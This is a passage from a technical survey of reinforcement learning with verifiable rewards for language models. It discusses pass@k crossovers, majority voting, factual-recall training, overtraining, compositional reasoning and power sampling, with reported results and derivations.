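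Most of the studies above don't report the base model's majority-vote accuracy (maj@k). Yue and colleagues discuss voting only to explain why they prefer pass@k, and Nath and colleagues compare single answers with pass@16. Their results show few gains came from problems like C, but can't distinguish gains on problems like A from gains on problems like B. The DeepSeek team, however, plotted maj@k before and after training.

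Li and colleagues report the accuracy of a vote before and after RLVR for one model family, OLMo, with 64 samples per question. The base model's default answer was right 12.7% of the time and its vote only 2.7%. After training on mathematics with gold rewards, a single answer was right 25.3% of the time and the vote 30.0%, while reachability fell from 74.0% to 60.7%.

The trained model's single answers beat the base model's vote by more than 22 points with no expansion of reach, but the vote is a weak baseline until someone rules out a problem with the samples or the counting. It scored far below the base model's own default answer, which suggests that most samples were unusable, or that the program counted some common piece of text as an answer.

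### A vote moved into single samples

*MEMENTO*, described in the first section, is a cleaner example because it reports voting results for models that were already competent. In nine comparisons (three models on three years of the AIME), retraining the models to summarize their reasoning lowered pass@64 by only 2.6 points on average. The original and retrained models could also solve almost the same set of problems.

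For all three models, a vote over two or three samples from the retrained model matched a single answer from the original. Reinforcement learning then recovered 7.6 of the 9.5 points of pass@1 that Qwen3-8B had lost on the 2026 AIME. The three-sample vote had recovered all 9.5, so reinforcement learning gave single samples most of the vote's gain.

The speed of the recovery is a clue to what the vote corrected. With random tie-breaking, a vote over two answers is exactly as accurate as one answer. If both answers are correct it wins, and if one is correct it wins half the time, which gives

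$$p^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

Even with three answers, the gain can't exceed 14.8 points on any problem, and it is that large only when $p$ is two-thirds and the wrong answers never agree. Qwen3-8B needed an average gain of 9.5 points over 30 problems, some of which it solved nearly always or never. Disagreement among answers alone can hardly explain that. Some responses probably ended without an answer and weren't counted in the vote, in which case reinforcement learning may have helped partly by teaching the model to finish. Either way, these were mostly problems like A.

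### Which crossovers are statistically real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) challenges the crossover that Yue and colleagues made famous, pointing out that a crossing between two plotted curves may be noise. Researchers calculate pass@100 and pass@101 from the same samples, so their errors are almost identical. Separate error bars at each *k* therefore can't establish that one model is ahead at small *k* and behind at large *k*.

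Yang calculates the difference in pass@k between the two models on each problem. Yang then randomly reweights the problems, using the same weight for a problem at every *k*, to estimate how much the whole difference curve could vary. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossover only if the band lies above zero at some *k* and below zero at a larger *k*.

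By this standard, most of the public evidence was weak. Nine trained models were tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves crossed for all four, but only the 7B model passed the test. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of tests. The other crossovers could still be real. In one of the comparisons, Yang estimates that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss of the expected size.

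Using more problems would help detect the loss more than drawing more samples for each one. In one simulation with about a million samples in total, the chance of detecting the loss was 88% with 4,000 problems, but 49% with 1,000 problems and four times as many samples per problem.

The token limit also affects whether the curves cross. On the same 1,000 problems, the curve for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, didn't cross its base model's at a limit of 8,000 tokens. The curves crossed without statistical support at 16,000 and with support at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses but only 12.2% of the trained model's, so it hid part of what the base model could do and exaggerated the gain from training.

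Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems, with the 32,000-token limit and 128 samples per problem.

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, starting between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, starting between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
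| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Crossovers occur for some models but not all, and here the losses at large *k* were much smaller than the gains at *k* = 1. A loss of two points is about 21 problems. The trained model is still the better choice for single answers in all four cases.

### The same starting rate, different results

Yang found that the base model's success rate on a problem doesn't determine whether training helps or hurts, as it would if crossovers came from training improving easy problems and making hard ones worse. The base model had solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 samples. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. The contrast held in each half of the new samples, with 53 and 52 correct out of 64 on the first problem and none on the second.

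Uneven changes of this kind can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of samples, and training raises one rate to 40% and lowers the other to zero. Mean pass@1 rises from 5% to 20%. Mean pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%, because 128 samples almost always included a correct answer to each problem before training, and now they include one only for the first.

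For each of the two 1.5B models in the table, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one correct answer before training to none after it. The reported differences imply that DeepScaleR newly solved 12 problems and ProRL 11. Success rates rose on many other hard problems. Among problems that the base model had solved exactly once and the trained models still solved, the median success rate was seven times as high as before.

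Some of the 33 losses must be due to chance. If the base model's true success rate is one in 128, a second set of 128 samples has a 37% chance of containing no correct answer. Among the problems the base model solved exactly once, 59% had no correct answers after DeepScaleR's training and 44% after ProRL's, so ProRL's rate is only slightly above chance. Yang checked whether such losses were permanent in an earlier ProRL comparison with a lower token limit, and 13 of the 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 samples each.

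On the lost problems, the model nearly always gave a correctly formatted answer. A single wrong answer accounted for 51–58% of responses, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the model still solved. About half the time, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. These problems started out much like B, but the favoured wrong answer became more common even though a checker assigned the reward.

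The increase in the wrong answer's probability probably comes from updates on other problems. Training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers in general, and on a problem where correct responses rarely appear, nothing counteracts this effect.

The wrong answer can be very persistent. On one olympiad problem with the answer 179/250, the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 responses. In one response it correctly identified an overlap between certain corner regions, which was the key to the solution, but then rejected the correction and returned to 89/125. On nine lost problems, Yang also gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution by the base model. ProRL never reached a correct answer from the first 128 tokens, and did so only 17% of the time even from the first 4,096.

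In a more controlled comparison, Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with versions of GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 samples, and at 4,096 they were behind by 10 to 17 problems. Only one of these crossovers met Yang's standard. The fine-tuned model was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at 4,096 samples, though it had learned from solutions it didn't generate. With one sample, however, it gained only 12 points, compared with 23 for the GRPO model whose crossover met the standard.

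On a separate set of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem in 256 samples, and the GRPO models gave about four. The most common answer's share of the samples rose from 51% to 83–85%. A single sample from a trained model therefore matches that model's most common answer about five times in six, whether or not that answer is correct.

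## Where verified training goes past the base model's vote

Unlike most of the studies in the previous section, *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the base model's vote, on a task where voting is almost useless.

### Recalling facts

Three models were told to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase, without any reasoning. GRPO then trained each model on gold rewards, with five sampled answers per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was correct, so correct answers worded differently from the reference still counted.

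| Accuracy before → after (%) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

These are greedy answers to test questions. A vote over 32 samples from the original models was only slightly better than one greedy answer, and voting over 8 or 64 samples made no meaningful difference. On the first three datasets, every trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's vote.

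When a model answers in three words without reasoning first, there are no chains of reasoning that lead to the same answer for a vote to add up. The model's greedy answer is usually already its most probable one, so a vote mostly returns the same answer. The gains from training must therefore come largely from questions like Problem B, where the model's most probable answer was wrong.

One weakness in the comparison is that the vote counted answers as the same only if their text matched after simple normalization, whereas the judge accepted any correct wording. If a model's correct samples are split between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", a wrong answer can win the vote. This seems to have happened on some questions, because the greedy answer was sometimes wrong even though more than half of 128 samples were correct.

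To keep training facts out of the tests, Yang and colleagues searched for pairs of similar training and test questions, had a language model decide whether both asked for the same fact, and dropped the test question if so. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. After the same filtering, training on one dataset also improved accuracy on the other datasets except SimpleQA.

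People also graded 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the human graders rejected, but it rejected some correct ones, more often before training. Accuracy in this sample rose from 45% to 59% by the judge's grades and from 56% to 64% by the human grades. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of what the models learned was to word their answers in a way the judge recognizes.

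Training was more likely to correct a wrong answer when the original model had sampled the right one more often. On Natural Questions, it corrected about 84% of the failed questions on which at least 65 of 128 samples had been right, and about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right. Where none of the 128 had been right, it still corrected 6–13%. Yang and colleagues conclude that training makes facts the model already stores easier to recall. The pass@*k* curves support this. One or two samples from the trained model did as well as 16 to 32 from the original, but the gap between the models was much smaller by 256 samples.

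The most useful training questions were those with no correct answer in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone gave 83% of the full gain. Equally large sets of questions gave 70% if the model sometimes answered them correctly and 31% if it usually did. If the right answer has a probability of 0.005, about 25 of every 1,000 groups of five samples will contain it. GRPO gives a single success in a group of five four times the weight of each failure. The model learns little from questions it usually gets right, because most of their groups contain only identical rewards.

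But training didn't help on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions that the models almost always got wrong. A model that gets a question wrong in all 128 samples may rarely recall the fact or may never have learned it, and SimpleQA probably contains many more facts that the models never learned.

The trained model gives in one or two samples what a perfect judge could have picked from a few dozen, so the result can fairly be called amortized search over short answers, with the judge rather than a vote as the selector. But nobody ran a search on the test questions, so the model must have learned some general way of recalling stored facts, though it's not clear what. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found similar gains when models could reason before answering, but the trained models' reasoning was not better in any way a human reader could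 recognize.

### Problems with no success in 256 samples

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for mathematics problems that a model fails before training and solves afterward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set and drew 256 new samples per test problem at six points during training. The base model had failed 265 problems from three other benchmarks in all 256 samples. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once.

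Most of these 70 could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. If all 265 problems were like this and training changed nothing, about 60 would still appear to become solvable.

Repeated successes are better evidence. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the success rate on a problem hadn't changed and the two sets of samples contained five correct responses in total, all five would fall in the second set only 3% of the time. After two passes, three problems had gone from zero to five or more correct, and 11 did so at one or more of the six checkpoints. With so many problems and checkpoints, a few of these could be due to chance. Training probably raised the success rate on some problems, but five correct responses in 256 is still only 2%, far too low to help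 a user who draws a single answer or takes a vote.

So 256 failures show that a solution is rare, but the model may still be able to find one. They make a success rate above about 1.2% unlikely. It would take about 3,000 failures to make a rate above one in 1,000 equally unlikely.

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a clearer case. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write formal specifications for programs, starting from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on the task. Within 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, each of these 34 problems would have been equally likely to fall on either side, so the imbalance is very unlikely to be luck. The trained model also solved more problems with eight samples (88.2%) than the starting model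 did with 256 (85.7%).

Steady amplification can produce a sudden jump in the success rate, which some researchers take as a sign that the model has discovered something new. Suppose the odds of success start at one in 10,000 and double with each round of training. The success rate takes seven rounds to pass 1%, and seven more bring it to 62%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training runs with the same kind of curve, in which the share of solved training problems barely changed for a long time and then rose sharply.

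### How averages hide the gains

By the end of Chen and colleagues' run, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had never solved, but it failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved at least once. Average pass@256 reflects only the net loss of 114 problems. Yue and colleagues took this kind of decline as evidence against new abilities, but it can occur even if the model gains some.

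Chen and colleagues blame the losses on *overtraining*, which means continuing to train on problems where further improvement can no longer raise the metric of interest. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Raising its success rate from 12.5% to 90% greatly improves pass@1 but does not improve pass@256. The same updates also concentrate the model's probability on fewer responses across all problems. If this lowers the success rate on a harder problem from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 barely changes, but the chance of solving that problem in 256 samples drops from 92% to 23%.

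As training went on, the share of problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16% to 64%, so more of the training went to easy problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight samples. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it gives no training signal when every response fails. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. Training then shifted probability from the sampled wrong responses to other responses, some of them correct.

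The model could solve many of these training problems, but it will often fail eight times in a row on a problem it solves 5% of the time.

Amortized search doesn't describe this experiment well. The search found no solutions to the problems in the updates, so the model had nothing to imitate. It learned which responses to avoid, which makes a later search more productive but doesn't replace it. The same holds for the full method that Chen and colleagues recommend, which gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems, and left it about the same as the base model's on two larger benchmarks. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks they tested.

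### Choosing a schedule and guessing a length

It is hard to tell from a final answer in mathematics how the model reached it. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, therefore chose two tasks in which they could check the choices behind the answer. In activity scheduling, the model sees 5 to 16 activities with start and end times. It must find the largest set of activities that don't overlap, then report the set and its size. Each problem has exactly one best set, and a simple method always finds it: sort the activities by end time, then take, in order, each one that starts after the last chosen one has ended.

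They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding only the number, and tested it on lists of lengths that didn't occur in training.

| Share of test problems, 256 samples each | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vote gives the right number | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| At least one sample has the exact schedule | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Vote gives the exact schedule | 0.004 | 0.34 |

At least one of the original model's samples had the right number on nearly every problem, but that means little because the answer is a small whole number, which 256 guesses will probably include. The exact schedule is much harder to guess. The trained model's most common schedule was right on 34% of problems, more than twice the share on which any of the original model's samples had the right schedule. The trained model's single answers must also have been right more often than the original model's most common schedule, which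 was right on only 0.4%.

Some of this gain could come from better ordering, because a correct set of chosen activities counted as wrong unless the model listed them in order of end time. But that can't explain why the vote on the number also improved so much.

The second task was to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In the list 7, 2, 4, 9 it is 2, 4, 9, with length 3. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the model only for getting the length right, it soon stopped reasoning and just wrote an answer. Its vote on the length improved, but it remained poor at finding the subsequence itself.

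The researchers suggest that the model had learned to estimate the length from rough features of the list, and they show that a statistical model predicts its answers well from such features. This is weak evidence of guessing, because those features include simple approximations to the correct method, so a perfect solver's answers should be predictable too. The answers became more predictable when the researchers rewarded the exact subsequence and the model got better at finding it. The model's low accuracy on the subsequence is stronger evidence that it was guessing the length.

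With rewards for the exact sequence, the vote was correct on about 40% of subsequence problems, compared with 8% under the length reward. On scheduling problems, it was correct about 72% of the time. So the model could learn more of the method on both tasks when guessing was no longer rewarded.

Even then, the model didn't follow the textbook procedure for scheduling. Its responses often began with a list of activities supposedly sorted by end time, but the whole list was correctly sorted only about 2% of the time. The model must have chosen activities some other way, perhaps by comparing a few at a time.

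The scheduling result is better described as amortized search over ways of working than over complete schedules for the test problems, since 256 samples from the original model usually didn't contain the right schedule. Among the responses to a training problem, the reward reinforced whichever habits led to the right number more often. These included choosing activities more carefully for schedules, but for subsequences a quick estimate did well enough, and the reward didn't distinguish it from careful work.

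### How reliable steps multiply

A model can improve this much on long problems without learning any step that it could never do before. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, the success rate is

$$P = p^n$$

If a solution has ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.5, all ten succeed together about once in 1,024 tries. At 0.9 per step, all ten succeed about 35% of the time. Less than doubling the reliability of each step therefore makes the overall success rate more than 350 times as high. At 0.5 per step, 256 samples would contain a correct solution only 22% of the time.

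The same formula gives the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step is 90% reliable, a solution of about seven steps succeeds half the time, and raising reliability to 99% extends that length to about 69 steps.

Training that makes every step reliable can also go far beyond maj@64 without changing the model's most probable final answer. In the ten-step example, the correct result at each step may be more common than any particular mistake, as in Problem A. If the mistakes lead to many different final answers, the correct one can be the most probable even at one in 1,024. A vote over 64 samples would almost never find it, though a vote over an enormous number of samples would. Voting after every step would find it much sooner, since 16 samples at each of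 ten steps is only 160 single-step samples.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this account directly in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rule for combining two elements. In one, the elements are forward and backward moves whose lengths are written in a code. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on problems that needed one operation, then tested them on problems that needed two to five.

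Some test problems had no correct answer in 128 samples before training. After training, 22.6% of these had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and their average success rate was about 60%. A vote can't select an answer that never appears, so on these problems a single answer from the trained models was better than a 128-sample vote from the original models. The researchers also measured the models' success rate on each operation separately. The product of these rates predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

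Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because they define a capability by what a model can solve within a limited number of samples. But they also say the original model could already do the individual steps. In their example, five steps that each succeed 30% of the time all succeed together about 0.24% of the time. A model with that success rate would fail 128 times in a row on 73% of such problems. Some of the improvement may also be in the single operations themselves, since rewards were close to zero even on these at the start of training.

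This is still amortized search if the search is over steps. Sampling easily found correct single operations, and training made the model perform them reliably. Searching over whole solutions would have taken hundreds of samples to find each correct one, and many more for longer problems.

### When a chain is harder than its steps

However, steps often aren't independent. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school word problems so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of the problems when they were given separately. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.7% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%.

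| Accuracy (%) by chain length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Trained on single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Trained on chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Trained on chains of one, then two, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems improved the model on single problems but barely helped it with chains of problems. Motwani and colleagues explain this with a second kind of reliability, needed for tasks such as keeping track of earlier results and putting them in the right place. A model can't practise these tasks on problems with only one part.

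The evidence from other long tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one Qwen model solved 75.8% of short agent tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. If errors were independent, the second figure would be 33%. But the ten models in that study solved on average 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives. Agents can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, which the calculation doesn't account for.

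He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found much the same as Motwani and colleagues when they trained models to update lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single operations didn't reliably help with sequences of operations, while training on sequences helped with both. They explain that errors add up over a sequence, and that sequences lead to situations that are rare in training on single operations. For example, a model that has only ever inserted one item into a tidy list may do badly on a list it has already changed ten times.

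This may explain why the steps multiplied neatly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In their systems, combining two elements gives another element of the same kind, so the second operation in a problem looks much like a training example. In a chain of word problems, however, the second problem contains a gap that the model has to fill with an earlier result.

It isn't settled whether a model can learn to combine steps from reinforcement learning alone. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. In the setting *Select and Improve* (2026) studied, by contrast, reinforcement learning took a model from two-part problems to longer ones if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought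 no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The difference probably depends on whether the starting model ever combined the parts in its samples, since a checker can reward only what the model tries.

Motwani and colleagues' most successful method deals with this by lengthening the chains gradually. Training directly on chains of five gave the model too few successes to learn from. Training on chains of up to three raised its success rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before it had trained on any chains of that length. A group of eight samples would then contain at least one correct solution 74% of the time instead of 43%, so the next stage had more successes to learn from. On chains of six to eight, longer than any in training, the final model still did much better than the original, even at 128 samples.

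This is close to expert iteration with problems that get longer at each stage, much as a model trained with STaR learned longer sums once it could do shorter ones. After all the stages, the model can reach solutions the original model would almost never have sampled.

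## Power sampling: finding likely responses, then training the model to give them

Selecting among whole responses by the model's own likelihood requires neither a reference answer nor a comparison of final answers, so it works even when there are no final answers to count. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used this likelihood to draw single responses from base models, and these were often about as accurate as responses from models trained with GRPO. If this held generally, gold rewards would add little to what the base model's probabilities already contain.

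### The power distribution

Karan and Du sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

If one response is twice as probable as another under the base model, it is four times as probable with $\alpha=2$ and 16 times as probable with $\alpha=4$, the value Karan and Du use for reasoning tasks. As $\alpha$ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the most probable response.

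Lowering the sampling temperature to $1/\alpha$ raises the probability of each next *token* to the power $\alpha$ and rescales at every step, which gives a different distribution from raising the probability of the whole response to that power. Suppose a response starts with "Let" with probability 0.40 or "We" with probability 0.60. After "Let" there is only one way to continue. After "We" there are three equally likely ways, so each of those responses has probability 0.20. With $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling gives "Let" a weight of $0.40^2=0.16$ and "We" a weight of $0.60^2=0.36$, so the probability of "Let" drops to 0.31. Under the power distribution, "Let" has the same weight but "We" has only $3\times0.20^2=0.12$, so the probability of "Let" rises to 0.57.

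Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of this difference. Relative to low temperature, the power distribution multiplies the odds of token $u$ against token $v$ by

$$e^{(\alpha-1)(H_v-H_u)}$$

where $H$ is the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$, a measure of how spread out the continuations after a token are. In the example it is $\log 3$ after "We" and 0 after "Let", so the factor is 3. Computing it exactly requires the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is why no cheap adjustment to the next-token probabilities can reproduce the power distribution.

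### Why this is not a majority vote

Suppose ten different responses lead to answer X, each with probability 0.05, and a single response with probability 0.20 leads to answer Y. The remaining 0.30 is spread over 300 responses with other answers, at 0.001 each. A vote over many samples picks X, which has half the total probability. Power sampling with $\alpha=2$ gives X a weight of $10\times0.05^2=0.025$ and Y a weight of $0.20^2=0.040$, so Y becomes the more likely answer.

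| Probability of each answer | α = 1 (base model) | α = 1.3 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Mild sharpening makes both X and Y more likely and the scattered answers less likely. Y overtakes X at about $\alpha=1.66$, which helps if the correct answer has one strongly preferred derivation rather than many. In Huang and colleagues' tests with up to 50 samples per question, voting generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most likely response did.

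### A search by rewriting

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses in the power distribution, so Karan and Du use a Markov chain method called Metropolis–Hastings, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities:

1. The model writes 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The program either accepts the new version or keeps the old one, by a random rule that favours likelier text.
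4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the process repeats until the response is finished.

The rule in step 3 is simplest if the rewrites come from the base model at temperature 1. The program then accepts a new version with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\pi(y_{\text{new}}\mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{old}}\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

With $\alpha=4$, the sampler always accepts a rewrite that is likelier than the current version, and accepts one that is half as likely with probability 1/8. If the rewrites are sampled at low temperature, the acceptance rule needs an extra correction. With enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution exactly, though ten per block may be far too few.

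On MATH-500, where responses averaged 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiple grows with length, because a rewrite of a longer response replaces more tokens. By the same formula, it would be 40 for a response of 3,072 tokens. The user also waits longer, because the rewrites have to happen one after another, unlike the samples for a vote.

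| Accuracy of one response (%) | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

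GRPO trained the models on mathematics problems, while HumanEval tests programming. For the two Qwen models, GRPO scored three to four points higher than power sampling on mathematics but lower on programming. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO barely improved that model even on mathematics. Low temperature alone accounts for much of power sampling's gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it provides 19.4 of the 25.2 points without extra computation.

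Repeated power samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also solved more MATH-500 problems than repeated samples from the GRPO model, so power sampling preserved more variety.

Later work tried to make the search use less computation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that rewriting from a uniformly random position wastes computation, since most tokens are nearly certain under the model. They concentrate the rewrites where the next token is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

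### What it takes to learn the most likely response

Searching at query time takes extra compute for every prompt, which is a reason to train the model to give the result without searching. Huang and colleagues' theory of amortized sharpening covers the extreme case, in which the trained model should give the base model's most probable response, $y^*(x)$, to a prompt $x$. They call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives $y^*(x)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

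Getting $\delta$ below 0.5 is enough in practice. If a complete response has probability above 0.5, each of its tokens also has probability above 0.5 given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding will find it.

The difficulty of the task depends on how often the base model already samples $y^*(x)$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

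This is the average number of samples needed to draw the most probable response once. In the example with X and Y, it is 5. It can be very large for long responses. If the most probable response has 500 tokens with probability 0.99 each, it appears about once in 150 samples. If each token has probability 0.95, it appears less than once in 100 billion samples.

The algorithm they analyse draws $N$ responses per prompt, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes on it. Since the average number of draws needed is $C$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts can need more than $C/\epsilon$, so $N$ has to be around $C/\epsilon$. The number of prompts also grows as $1/\epsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\delta$, the total number of samples is about

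$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of responses to each prompt and evaluates their likelihoods can do much better. A variant that decides separately for each prompt how many responses to draw gets around this limit, and its total grows only as $1/\epsilon$. The guarantee assumes that one of the possible models reproduces the best-of-$N$ distribution exactly.

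Reinforcement learning with likelihood as the reward can sometimes avoid the dependence on $C$ by deliberately exploring responses that the base model rarely gives. The proof assumes that the most likely response is clearly more probable than the next most likely, and that the set of models is simple enough to explore efficiently.

These results guarantee that a model can learn to give likely responses, but whether those responses are correct has to be tested empirically. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, correct responses tended to be more likely than wrong ones for every model and task they examined. After they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on the most likely of 50 responses to each MATH problem, its sampled answers were 19% more accurate, in relative terms, than the original model's greedy answers. On GSM8K the gain was only 2%. For fine-tuning, they chose combinations of model and task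 on which selection by likelihood already looked promising, and they reported the best checkpoint of each run.

### Distilling power samples

Tomihari and Sato connect power sampling to reinforcement learning through the KL-regularized optimum from the section on STaR and GRPO, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/b}$. If the reward is the response's own log-probability, the result is

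$$\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi(y\mid x)/b}=\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/b}$$

before rescaling. This is the power distribution with $\alpha=1+1/b$, so $\alpha=4$ corresponds to a penalty weight of one third.

They don't optimize that objective directly, because it would require new samples from the model throughout training. Their method, *power self-distillation*, draws power samples from the base model once, stores them, and trains a student $q$ to maximize

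$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad y_i\sim\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, both approaches have the same optimum. The student starts as a copy of the base model and never sees a correct answer.

Tomihari and Sato also show when this should improve accuracy. As $\alpha$ increases, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the log-probability. For a reward of 0 or 1, that covariance is

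$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar\ell_{\text{correct}}-\bar\ell_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the current success rate and the $\bar\ell$ terms are the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong responses. Sharpening therefore helps only while correct responses are likelier on average. If X is the correct answer in the earlier example, accuracy first rises, because most wrong responses are very unlikely. Once these have almost disappeared, Y is the main competitor, and more sharpening takes accuracy down to 4%.

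The experiments used 500 training problems from MATH. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Model | Sampling | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | temperature 1 | 50.8 |
| Base | temperature 0.25 | 68.3 |
| Base | power sampling | 71.4 |
| Distilled | temperature 1 | 64.3 |
| Distilled | temperature 0.25 | 72.2 |

At low temperature, one response from the distilled model is about as accurate as a power sample from the base model, so training gave this model the full benefit of the search. But that benefit was small, since low-temperature sampling from the base model already scores 68.3%, which is higher than the distilled model's score at temperature 1.

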